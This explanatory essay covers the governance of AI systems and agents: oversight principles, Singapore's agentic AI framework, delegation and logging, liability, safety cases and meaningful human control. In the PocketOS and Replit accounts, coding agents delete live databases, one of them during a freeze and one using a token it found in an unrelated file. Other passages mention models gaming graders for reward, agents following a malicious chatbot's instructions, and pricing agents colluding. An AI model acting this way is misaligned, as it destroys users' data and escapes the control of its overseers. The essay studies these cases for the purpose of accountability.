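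By 2026, developers were using some of these methods on leading models during training. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor that reads the model's activations detected awareness of the grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. The true share could be higher or lower. Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5 adds that the model increasingly tracked whether it could exploit its environment for reward, and that this could affect what it did. These are useful findings about a specific tendency, and a tester who saw only the outputs might miss them.

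A law that required providers to explain fully how their models work would therefore be impossible to obey, and companies would probably respond with documents that only sound like explanations. A more modest law could require providers of the most powerful models to give qualified auditors secure access to the weights, the training records and the company's own monitors, and permission to retrain a copy. The auditors might still fail to explain the model, but they could check whether the 5% figure is correct.

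## Do the principles still work when the AI system acts on its own?

The four principles developed around a person who reads a system's output and then decides what to do. An AI agent may finish acting before anyone has read anything. Suppose the recruiter tells an agent to fill the dozen jobs. For each of the 900 applicants, it opens the application, checks the qualifications, updates the database, writes a message and sends it. That makes 4,500 actions, and approving them at ten seconds each would take her 12.5 hours.

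An agent also has more chances to make mistakes in a long task. If it gets each step right 99.5% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will complete a 300-step task without a mistake only 22% of the time. One mistake can also cause others. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives the example of an agent that invents an inventory figure, leading to later orders that are too large or too small.

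Agents from different companies can add to the problem of many hands. IMDA warns that pricing agents might watch one another's prices and settle on higher ones, so customers would pay too much even though no company had told its agent to collude.

### Limits in place of constant approval

The announcement from Singapore's digital ministry, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), describes the framework as the first comprehensive guide to using AI agents responsibly. IMDA revised the framework in May after comments from more than 60 companies. According to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, following it is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

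IMDA accepts that people can't continuously oversee every agent. It advises deployers to limit in advance which tools and data an agent can use, and to require approval only for serious actions. These include high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, and unusual behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's job. Users can add their own limits, for example on the price of a purchase.

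A deployer's responsibility therefore lies mostly in how it sets up the agent. IMDA prefers technical barriers to written instructions, and an incident at the software community SaaStr shows why. Fortune (2025) reports the SaaStr founder's account that an agent from the coding company Replit deleted live data on more than 1,200 executives during a freeze meant to prevent any changes. If the agent had not had permission to alter the live database, it could not have deleted the data, however it interpreted the freeze.

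Dayos, a company that automates office work, sorts its own IT requests by how much harm a mistake could do, whether anyone could reverse the mistake, and whether a person could realistically review the work. An AI agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample afterwards. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem but needs an engineer's approval to fix it. The agent doesn't work on the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Dayos itself supplied this account to IMDA and gave no error rates, so the account is evidence that the arrangement is workable but doesn't show whether it is safe.

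Asking a person to approve only the serious actions helps less when there are many of them. Once the agent has filled the 12 jobs, it has 888 rejections to send, and IMDA counts sending a message as irreversible. If the recruiter approves all 888 with one click, she again accepts a ranking she hasn't checked. It would be better to hold the rejections for two days while she reads a random sample and the applications closest to the cut-off.

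IMDA also advises deployers to block actions by default when no approver is available, and to measure how often approvers refuse and how quickly they answer. A low refusal rate could mean either automation bias or an excellent agent, so deployers should occasionally insert a request that the approver ought to refuse.

Google and three Singapore government bodies have tested agents that operate a computer as a person would. When the agents helped people apply for social assistance, they often included personal details that the application didn't need. In another test, instructions from a malicious chatbot sometimes led agents to visit arbitrary web addresses. A list of permitted websites would prevent the second failure but not the first, because the application website would be on the list.

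### A chain from the agent back to a person

An employer can answer for an agent's action only if someone can establish whose agent it was. IMDA recommends giving each agent its own cryptographically verifiable identity, tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent. It also recommends that the organisation keep a central list of these identities and record whether an agent is acting independently or for a particular person.

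Authenticated delegation adds proof of what that person authorised. In 2025 Tobin South and colleagues proposed extending existing login standards so that an agent carries linked credentials for its user, itself and its authority. In the hiring case, the recruiter might authorise an agent to read the applications and book interviews until Friday. With her permission, that agent lets a scheduling agent read her calendar and make bookings, but nothing else. When the scheduling agent contacts an outside video-call company, the company can check the credentials and trace the request back to her.

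If H is the set of actions open to the recruiter, A the set she delegates and S the set the scheduling agent receives, the rule is

S ⊆ A ⊆ H.

Each set of powers must fall within the next, so nobody can delegate a power they lack. IMDA recommends much the same rule, and also recommends that an agent's powers be temporary and, by default, non-transferable.

Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data privacy company, uses a similar method for its payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues the agent a credential that lists the employee records it can use, the expense rules and the maximum total payment. Hardware blocks any action outside those limits. The agent could still approve a false expense claim that met the rules.

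IMDA acknowledges that current login systems are usually designed for a single person and work poorly when an agent serves several people or creates further agents. Its own advice also has a gap. An identity tied only to a department doesn't identify a particular person, so a deployer that wants someone to be answerable has to add a name.

Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, reviewed 122 studies and built from them a framework that assigns accountability in four layers:

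- **The model:** its provider answers for its identity and the basis of its training.
- **The application:** the developer and the deployer answer for the safeguards around the model.
- **Human review:** the deployer and a qualified professional answer for the checks on its output.
- **Governance:** the deployer, as a company, answers for audits, incidents and redress.

Chaturvedi and colleagues think accountability most often breaks down between the first two layers, because a deployer can't give orders to the model's provider. They also acknowledge that the framework depends on a person reviewing each output before acting on it, which is impossible with agents. For agents, they suggest authorisation in advance, limits on the number of actions, and ways to interrupt an agent and reverse what it has done. Nobody has validated the framework, and extending it to agents remains future work.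 The paper also describes the EU's duties for high-risk AI as having applied since August 2026, although the EU postponed them.

### Logs and disclosure

Besides the usual audit records, an agent's log has to show which agent took each action, on whose authority and with which tool. IMDA also advises deployers to log messages between agents and make sure nobody can delete the record of a failure. Cranefield and Oren point out that an accountable agent may itself need to decide what information to keep. This could make its explanations more useful, but the deployer would still need a separate log in case the agent left out evidence of its own mistake.

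For transparency, IMDA wants organisations to tell people at the point of contact that they are dealing with an agent, what it may do, and which human to contact if it goes wrong. Other companies' software may also need to identify agents. A bank that can tell a payment request comes from an agent could delay it or ask the account holder to confirm. But an agent that uses a person's password looks to the bank like that person.

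### Nine seconds at PocketOS

In one of the best-documented agent failures, PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, lost its live database on 24 April 2026 (AI Incident Database, *Railway API*). Its founder, Crane, gives the company's side in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

PocketOS was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of a system for testing, when it found that a login credential didn't match. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It looked for an access token, a string of characters that works like a password, and found one in an unrelated file. The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the backups stored with the data.

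The most recent copy that PocketOS could restore was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental businesses had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct the bookings from payments, calendars and emails. Tom's Hardware reported that Railway later recovered the data.

When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it listed rules it had broken. He calls this a confession, but Futurism cautions that an account based on the AI's diagnosis of itself is not entirely reliable. The rule on destructive commands that the agent quoted was about git, a tool for tracking changes to code, and its wording didn't cover databases. Crane's conclusion that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing" is still sound.

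Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane writes that PocketOS created it to manage web domains, had no warning that it could delete data, and had no narrower kind to choose from. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab replies for Railway that the company did offer tokens limited to one project or environment, but concedes that the process didn't make the choice obvious. He also explains that Railway's website delayed deletions for 48 hours, while the programming interface that the agent used carried them out at once. Railway has since added the delay to that interface.

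Both may be partly right. The narrower tokens that Abdelwahab describes are limited in where they work, but not in which operations they allow. So a token for managing the live site's domains might still have been able to delete the site's database.

| Question | Record that would answer it | Who should hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Which tokens did Railway offer, and which did PocketOS choose? | Log of the token's creation, with a copy of the screen | Railway |
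| Did PocketOS let the agent open the file containing the token? | Permission settings and a log of opened files | PocketOS and Cursor |
| Did anyone ask for the deletion? | Full transcript of the session | PocketOS and Cursor |
| Did the request come from an agent? | Request log with an agent identifier | Railway |

The record of the token's creation would have been the most useful evidence of who was responsible, because the two companies disagree mainly about how the token was created. PocketOS bears more of the responsibility if the screen clearly offered a suitable narrower token and PocketOS chose full access, while Railway bears more if it gave full access by default and didn't explain it. Freedom of the Press Foundation blames the loss partly on a decision to give the agent access to the live system. Crane's account is that nobody knowingly made that decision, and the permission settings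 would help to check this.

An agent identifier could have prevented the loss as well as helped to explain it. Railway's interface treated the request like one from any other script. If the agent had been able to use only a credential marked "staging", Railway could have refused to delete live data. But PocketOS would still have had to keep the agent from getting the old token.

### Calculating who caused the harm

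Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, propose a way to work out responsibility when several agents contribute to an accident. Each agent signs its messages and cites the earlier messages it is acting on, and a tamper-evident record stores them all. After an accident, the software discards commands that had no effect on the outcome. It then re-runs the events with some of the remaining commands changed or removed, to find the smallest set of changes that would have prevented the harm. A party's degree of responsibility is

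1 / (number of causes changed together + number of other facts held fixed).

If removing one agent's command would have prevented the accident, that agent scores 1. If two agents each sent a command that was enough to cause the accident, the software has to remove both commands to prevent it, so each agent scores 1/2. Failing to send a required command, such as an order to stop, also counts as a cause. Audita separately checks whether each party broke a duty set in advance. A party that helped cause the harm but broke no duty counts as involved but not culpable.

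Du and Chen tested Audita on teams of language models solving school maths problems, with faults added deliberately. They measured each method's error as the total difference between the responsibility it assigned and the correct assignment. The error was 0.589 for an AI judge that read the log, 0.223 for the best rival method, and 0.159 for the version of Audita that doesn't need the answers to the maths problems.

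They also simulated 300 robot accidents that were nobody's fault. Audita blamed nobody, while the AI judges always named a culprit, even though the instructions allowed them to answer "none". An organisation that asks a chatbot to investigate an incident may therefore be given a culprit when there is none.

The results are weaker evidence about real disputes. Du and Chen calculated the correct answers using the same concepts of cause and duty that Audita uses, so a low error shows that it applies them consistently, not that a court would agree. They didn't test it on physical robots or commercial systems. On ordinary logs that nobody can re-run, a reduced version of Audita identified the right agent 40.8% of the time, compared with 41.3% to 51.1% for the AI judges. Many deployers use models hosted by someone else, which they can't re-run exactly, so they would get statistical estimates at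 best.

The PocketOS case shows why causation alone can't determine who should pay for a loss. The loss required the agent's decision, a token it could access, the token's permission to delete data, and a host that deleted data immediately. Changing any one of these would have prevented the loss or allowed it to be quickly reversed, so each scores 1. The scores aren't shares, so they needn't add up to 1.

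The result would therefore depend on the parties' duties, for example whether Railway had to delay deletions and whether PocketOS had to keep its tokens away from agents. When Du and Chen changed the duties but not the causes, the finding of who was culpable changed in about 70% of cases. A contract that sets out those duties could matter as much as a good log in deciding who is culpable.

### Should the person who delegates answer for everything?

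In many legal systems, an employer must pay for harm that its employees wrongfully cause at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. A similar rule for AI agents would be simple for victims. The car rental businesses could claim compensation from PocketOS without having to understand Railway's tokens.

In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) argue on moral grounds that calling an AI agent autonomous doesn't excuse the people who trained it, set its permissions and put it to work. Engineers call a system autonomous when it can work without a prompt at each step, but philosophers following Kant reserve the word for beings that can give themselves moral laws. Medsker and Virmani argue that no current AI system can do this.

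They also give reasons why it can be unfair to blame one person for everything. No single person controls the whole chain of causes, agents act faster than people can intervene, and the law developed for human decisions made one after another. If Crane's account is right, he didn't know what the token could do, and nobody could have stepped in during those nine seconds. Blaming him for failing to stop the deletion would hold him responsible for something he couldn't have prevented, and it wouldn't close the responsibility gap.

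This objection is strong against blaming individuals, but employers' liability mainly makes the company pay. A company can fairly owe compensation for harm it didn't foresee, because it chose to use the agent and keeps the profits. The prospect of paying can also affect that choice. Suppose an agent saves a company £50,000 a year but has a 5% yearly chance of costing its customers £2 million. The expected loss is £100,000, so a company that has to pay would do better to leave the work to people, even if it can't make the agent any safer. A company with only £200,000 in assets can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is £10,000 and it would probably use the agent anyway.

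The comparison with employees is also limited, because an employee can lose a job or owe damages. Cranefield and Oren suggest that a rational software agent would prioritize goals it has to answer for, but a victim can't recover money from an agent that owns nothing. If only the deployer pays, a provider whose model often cheats has less reason to fix it.

Joint liability is therefore the fairest arrangement for agents too. The deployer should pay first, and hosts such as Railway should share the liability. The operator should answer personally only for what she could control, such as the permissions she granted and the warnings she ignored.

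## What other ways are there to govern the use of AI?

A government that doubts whether principles for users are enough can also set conditions for human control, require proof of safety before use, make someone pay for harm, give affected people rights against the system, or place duties on the AI itself. Some of these approaches are much older than modern AI, and each could fill gaps left by responsibility, accountability, auditability and transparency.

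### Meaningful human control

Campaigners against autonomous weapons popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" in the 2010s. They wanted people, not computers, to remain in control of lethal force and morally responsible for it. But a soldier who presses a button whenever a light comes on has almost no control over the attack, despite taking part in it.

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets out what real control would involve. It starts from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of when people are responsible for their actions. On that theory, a person is responsible only if they act through a process that responds to reasons and is their own. A severe phobia can prevent someone from meeting the first requirement, and brainwashing can prevent them from meeting the second. Santoni de Sio and van den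 Hoven treat an AI system as part of the process through which its makers and users act, and from this they derive two conditions for human control.

The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. What matters is how the system would behave if things were different. Suppose a recruiter wants to interview people who can do accounts. A hiring tool tracks that reason if it would pass two tests in a wide range of circumstances:

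- if an applicant could not do accounts, the tool would not recommend her
- if she could, the tool would recommend her.

A system can have a good record for the wrong reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background. It did well on its test pictures, but would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

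The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be able to understand both what it can do and that others may hold them responsible for its effects. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that the commander will make the moral decisions. The commander accepts that role but overestimates the weapon. Nobody understands both things, so there is a responsibility gap. Better training could close the gap by teaching the commander the weapon's limits, which writing the commander's name on a form would not do.

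Neither condition requires a person to approve every action. A city could keep self-driving cars under control by giving them separate lanes, so that they never have to make a difficult judgement about a cyclist. The approach is therefore well suited to AI agents, which act too often for anyone to review each step. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) develop it for such agents, using the example of a research leader whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour. She gives the agent rules and values and tells it when to refer a message to her, then inspects the results and revises her instructions. The agent has to track her broad commitments as well as her immediate wishes. Otherwise it could write a journalist an excellent reply that reveals a colleague's unpublished results.

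Baum and colleagues also argue that she must answer for what the agent does even if she was not at fault, because she had an earlier chance to take precautions. Answering for it here means owing people an explanation, which is not the same as being guilty or having to pay.

The main objection is that a system can be under meaningful human control and still do terrible things. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack meets both conditions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this, and describe control as necessary but not sufficient for a good system. They also leave open whose reasons the system should track. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, adds that the relevant reasons may not favour any single answer. If one applicant has more experience and another has better qualifications, neither may be the better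 choice overall, so a tool that ranks one above the other is not simply tracking the employer's reasons.

### Control in the weapons talks

Diplomats have spent more than a decade discussing autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which makes decisions by consensus. In March 2026 the draft text proposed "context appropriate human judgment and control", according to Al-Monitor (2026). In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) praised the more detailed July draft for its specific measures for human judgement and control, and for requiring that weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The ICRC also wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which the draft did not include.

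Some of those requirements were dropped. Yu (2026), in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, relays a Washington Post report that American and Russian diplomats revised the text intensively in the last 15 hours of the September talks. They reportedly removed both the wording on predictable and reliable operation and a rule requiring human review before an attack on a target chosen by AI. The report relied on anonymous sources, and neither government responded to the newspaper's questions.

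The experts did agree on a description of the weapons. It covers a combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Aurel Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that this leaves important questions open. Because the description depends on what the components can do, it might cover a sensor that only sometimes supplies data to a weapon.

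States also disagree about what control requires. In a statement recorded by the United Nations, Turkey said that the text's references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control of a weapon.

The idea of meaningful human control has given the debate over autonomous weapons a shared vocabulary but has not yet produced a treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the convention's 128 member states failed on 21 November to agree to negotiate a binding treaty. The United States and Russia were among the opponents, although campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. The experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting a text, and states will then decide whether it should be binding.

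### Safety engineering

Safety engineers try to find out how a system could cause harm before anyone uses it. One method of hazard analysis, developed by Nancy Leveson at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, examines each order that a person or program can give. Suppose a council uses a tool to choose housing benefit claims for checking, and an investigator can then order a payment to stop. The order could be dangerous in four ways:

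- the investigator stops a payment to a family whose claim is correct
- the investigator fails to stop a payment to a fraudster
- the order takes effect before the family has had time to reply
- the payment stays stopped after the family has proved its case.

Only the first two are mistakes about the claim itself. An audit of the tool's accuracy would miss the other two, even though a family could lose its home because of either.

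The engineer next estimates how often each danger would occur and adds safeguards. Suppose the tool chooses 840 correct claims a year for checking, and investigators wrongly stop the payment in 2% of those cases. That is about 17 families:

840 × 0.02 = 16.8.

If a second official has to confirm each order and catches 75% of the mistakes, about four families a year still wrongly lose their payments. But if the second official sees the first one's conclusion and tends to agree with it, they might catch only 25%, and about 13 families would wrongly lose their payments. The council therefore has to test whether the second official judges independently.

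A safety case presents the results in a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas installations after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. The operator has to make the argument, and the regulator can reject it. Part of the council's case might look like this.

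| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|
| A score alone cannot stop a payment | Staff try to stop a test payment using only a score, and the software refuses | Staff can stop payments by another route |
| Fewer than five families a year will lose payments wrongly | The second official reviews old cases with known answers | The official sees the first investigator's conclusion |
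| The council will notice if errors increase | Random checks each month, and an owner who can suspend the tool | The owner leaves and nobody takes over |

The best argument for safety cases is that they require an organisation to show that its system is safe enough before it affects anyone. Otherwise, a rejected applicant or a family left without benefits usually has to show that the system harmed them. The last column also gives an outside reviewer specific weaknesses to look for, which a general promise of accountability does not.

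AI researchers have begun to adapt safety cases to the most capable models. In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues described several arguments a developer could make that a model is safe, including that it is unable to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it, or that it would behave well even if it could cause one. The first argument gets weaker as models improve, so developers will increasingly need the others, which are harder to prove.

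The main objection to safety cases is that people who want approval may write a persuasive document instead of looking for danger. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people involved assumed that an aircraft with a long record of flying was safe anyway.

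Chatham House, a British policy institute, doubts that any finite amount of testing could reveal every way an AI system might fail, especially in an open and changing environment. A safety case is therefore more credible for a narrow benefits tool than for a general chatbot that people may use for almost anything. Whether a system is "safe enough" is also a political judgement as well as a technical one. An engineer can estimate that four families a year will wrongly lose their payments, but has no special authority to decide that four is acceptable.

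### Liability and insurance

Liability law can affect how organisations behave without prescribing procedures. Under a negligence rule, an organisation pays for harm only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays even if it was careful. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that strict liability needs only a fairly simple causal connection to the harm, whereas criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge and intention.

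An invented example shows how the two rules affect decisions. A company's AI system has a 5% chance each year of causing £1 million of harm. A precaution costing £30,000 a year would reduce the chance to 1%. The precaution is worth taking, because it costs less than the expected harm it prevents:

(0.05 − 0.01) × £1,000,000 = £40,000.

Negligence and strict liability both give the company a reason to take the precaution, provided that courts judge reasonable care correctly. They differ in who bears the remaining 1% risk, which has an expected cost of £10,000 a year. Suppose the system earns the company £35,000 a year before these costs. Under negligence, a company that takes the precaution doesn't pay for the remaining harm, so it makes £5,000. Under strict liability, it expects to lose £5,000, so it stops using the system. Stopping is the better result because the precaution and the remaining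 harm together cost more than the system earns. But if the system also has large benefits for other people, strict liability could discourage a use that is worthwhile overall.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies strict liability to software, including AI, in products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, but normally has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. The manufacturer remains liable for defects it introduces through later updates. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially.

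Proving a defect in an AI system could be very hard, so the directive helps claimants with the evidence. Once a claimant has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, while protecting its trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective in any of three situations:

- the company fails to disclose the evidence
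- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during normal use.

If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may only have to show that the product was likely defective, or that the defect likely caused the damage. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions. For example, a patient whose insulin pump gave them an overdose after a software update could win without explaining the model's internal calculations.

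The directive covers death, physical and psychological injury, damage to private property, and the loss or corruption of private data. It does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss, so it does not help a rejected job applicant or a family that wrongly loses its benefits. It applies mainly to manufacturers and other suppliers, not to deployers that only use the product.

The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022 for claims that depend on someone's fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission said this would make it easier to bring claims over discrimination in recruitment, for example. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.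 Claimants in such cases still depend on national rules, which may require them to prove what happened inside a system they have no access to.

Insurers can act as inspectors with money at stake. Hartford Steam Boiler, an American company founded in 1866, inspected the boilers it insured because it had to pay when they exploded. An AI insurer could charge less for a system that has passed independent tests. Compulsory insurance would also deter companies that couldn't pay for the harm they might cause, because the premium would have to cover the whole expected loss.

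But insurers need data on past losses to set prices, and AI systems change quickly. An insurer may prefer to exclude AI from its policies, or to charge all companies a similar price, which gives careful ones little reward.

The more basic objection to liability is that it depends on victims who know they were harmed and can afford to sue. If a hiring tool unfairly costs each of 1,000 applicants £200 in wasted effort, the total harm is £200,000, but no single applicant has a reason to hire a lawyer. Group actions can help, as can regulators who sue on the applicants' behalf.

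### Rights and participation

A rights-based approach starts with what the people affected by a system are entitled to demand, including that an organisation not use it at all. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled in favour of campaign groups that had challenged SyRI, a Dutch government system that combined data from many public bodies to pick out people for fraud investigations. The court found that the law behind SyRI violated the right to respect for private life, partly because outsiders could not check how the system worked, a problem that better training for its operators would not have solved.

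The EU AI Act brings rights into the decision to use a system through the fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27. Before first using most kinds of high-risk system, public bodies and private organisations that provide public services must describe:

- how they will use the system, for how long and how often
- which groups it is likely to affect, and what harm it could do to them
- how people will oversee it, and what the organisation will do if harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints.

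They must also notify the market surveillance authority of the results. Companies that use AI to assess people's credit or to price life and health insurance have the same duty, but an ordinary private employer with a hiring tool does not. The assessment is due to become compulsory in December 2027, along with the other rules for these systems. The Act encourages organisations to involve representatives of affected groups but does not require it, so a public authority could assess the effects of a benefits system without speaking to anyone who receives benefits.

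In *Algorithmic injustice* (2021), the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane argues that designers should begin with the people a system is likely to harm most, because they know things about its effects that others overlook. Her relational ethics treats people as inseparable from their relationships and circumstances, and draws on Black feminist thought and the southern African philosophy of ubuntu, among other traditions. She also argues that designers should try to understand why a pattern exists before they use it to make predictions. If people in one district make more mistakes on benefit forms because the form was badly translated, and a tool learns to investigate that district more often, the authority's failure would be counted as a sign of fraud.

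Birhane also sees fairness as changing over time, so an organisation can't settle it with one test before launch. But relational ethics doesn't provide a rule for making decisions when the people affected disagree, as claimants and taxpayers might. Organisations can also hold a consultation and ignore the results.

*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (Ahn, 2026) proposes that an organisation first exclude any use of AI that violates minimum rights, then compare the remaining options on performance and other criteria. Suppose a fraud tool finds 34 errors in 100 checks if it uses citizenship, and 30 if it does not. If using citizenship violates a right, the organisation must choose the version that doesn't use it, however valuable it would be to find the four extra errors. The proposal is conceptual and has no experimental results, and people would still have to agree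 on the minimum rights.

A right to refuse is most useful when the alternative is equally good. If 5% of an employer's 900 applicants asked for a person to assess them without the ranking tool, a recruiter who spent five minutes on each would need less than four hours. If half of them asked, she would need nearly a working week. An employer might then discourage refusals by making those applicants wait, and people who urgently need work would accept the tool. Claimants of a public benefit cannot go elsewhere, so the authority should at least have to meet the same deadlines for everyone.

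### Duties on the AI itself

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should design AI agents to obey the law, because agents will be increasingly capable of actions that would be illegal if a human performed them. Under this proposal, the law would place duties on agents without making them legal persons, so they would not gain a person's full rights. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) finds a precedent for this in Spanish law, which recognises some entities that have no legal personality.

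The best argument for requiring AI agents to obey the law is that a decent employee would refuse some orders. A government that wants to do something illegal usually needs many people to carry it out, and some of them may object, resign or tell a journalist. If AI agents that obeyed every order did the work, that protection would disappear. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, therefore want governments to verify, before giving agents official powers, that they will obey the law even when someone instructs them not to.

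Some developers publish rules for their models' behaviour. Anthropic's constitution for Claude describes the values the company wants the model to have and which should take priority when they conflict. OpenAI's Model Spec explains how its models should weigh instructions from the company, from businesses that build on the models, and from users. These documents let outsiders compare a model's behaviour with what its developer promised. But the developer writes the rules and can change them, and training does not guarantee that a model will follow them.

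Hernandez Delgado makes a similar objection to law-following AI. Legislators could create the legal duties fairly easily, but developers may not be able to train lasting obedience into a model. An agent might follow the law during tests and break it when it expects nobody to notice. Current models differ widely in how often they cheat, which suggests that developers can reduce bad behaviour but that buyers can't take good behaviour for granted.

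Another objection is that giving duties to machines may excuse the humans. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the EU consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea. A robot with no money can't compensate anyone, and its manufacturer could use its legal status to avoid liability, much as Air Canada tried to blame its chatbot. The same concern appears in the weapons talks, where Stop Killer Robots, in *Box V* (2026), welcomed draft wording that responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines.

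O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal is easier to defend than electronic personhood because it doesn't have to remove any human duty. Fines and prison sentences don't deter software, so the agent's duties have to be enforced through the people who provide and deploy it. The provider would have to build an agent that refuses illegal orders, and the deployer would have to avoid using one that doesn't.

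### The five approaches in the Dutch case

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a risk model helped choose which families officials checked, and a harsh repayment policy then ruined many who had made small mistakes. The table shows what each approach would have added.

| Approach | What it would have required | Of whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control | A model that responds to signs of error rather than citizenship, and an official who understands it and accepts responsibility for it | The tax authority's designers and managers | Before launch and after each change |
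| Safety engineering | Evidence that a small mistake could not ruin a family, and a limit at which recoveries stop | The tax authority, with an independent reviewer | Before launch and after each warning |
| Strict liability | Full compensation without proof of fault | The state | After the harm |
| Rights and participation | Reasons, a hearing before any demand for money, and parents' involvement in the policy | Parliament, the tax authority and the courts | Before the policy began and at each decision |
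| Duties on the AI | Refusal to use citizenship unlawfully | The system, through its developer | At each score |

Safety engineering and rights would have had the best chance of preventing the disaster, because both apply to the repayment policy as well as the model. A hazard analysis should have identified the danger of demanding that a family repay a whole year's benefit, regardless of why officials had investigated it. But an authority under political pressure might have listed only missed fraud as a hazard. Parents who took part in the analysis would have quickly raised the danger of repayment demands.

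Meaningful human control would have helped less than its name suggests. Politicians wanted tough action against fraud and the system delivered it, so if only their reasons counted, it may have come close to meeting the tracking condition. The result would have been different only if the designers had also had to track the parents' reasons, or the principle that a penalty should fit the mistake.

Under strict liability, parents would not have had to prove fault, but the Product Liability Directive would not have covered their financial losses. The threat of having to pay compensation also deters a tax authority less than it deters a company, because the money comes from taxpayers.

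A legal duty on the AI itself would probably have achieved the least. The risk model calculated scores and could not interpret the law. An agent that simply obeys the law also gives no protection against a bad law. Even a modern agent that followed the law perfectly might have demanded full repayment, because the highest administrative court accepted for years that the law required it.

### Which approaches could replace principles?

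Meaningful human control fits most easily with the existing principles because it makes responsibility more precise. An organisation would still name an owner for each system, but it would also have to show that the owner understands the system and that the system responds to the right reasons.

Safety cases can work alongside principles, but for a dangerous and well-defined use they could replace much of the usual paperwork. An organisation that has to prove a specific claim about harm doesn't also need a general statement that it values safety. It would still need to keep records and tell people about the system, because those affected can't challenge a safety case they never see.

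Strict liability comes closest to fully replacing these frameworks. A legislature could abolish most duties on deployers, make them pay for all the harm their systems cause, and leave them to work out how to prevent it. This might work for delivery robots that damage parked cars, because the owner can see the damage and prove what it cost. It would work badly for hiring and benefits, where people often can't tell that a system harmed them. Few of them would bring claims unless the systems were already transparent and auditable.

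Rights set limits on the other approaches. A use of AI that violates a basic right is unacceptable even if it has a good safety case or generous insurance. Within those limits, affected people still need responsibility, accountability, auditability and transparency, because a right to contest a decision is of little use unless they are told about the decision, there is a record of it, and someone has to answer for it.

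Duties on the AI should only add to those of its provider and deployer. A legislature that adopts them should also state that an agent's breach of the law never reduces what its provider or deployer owes the victim.
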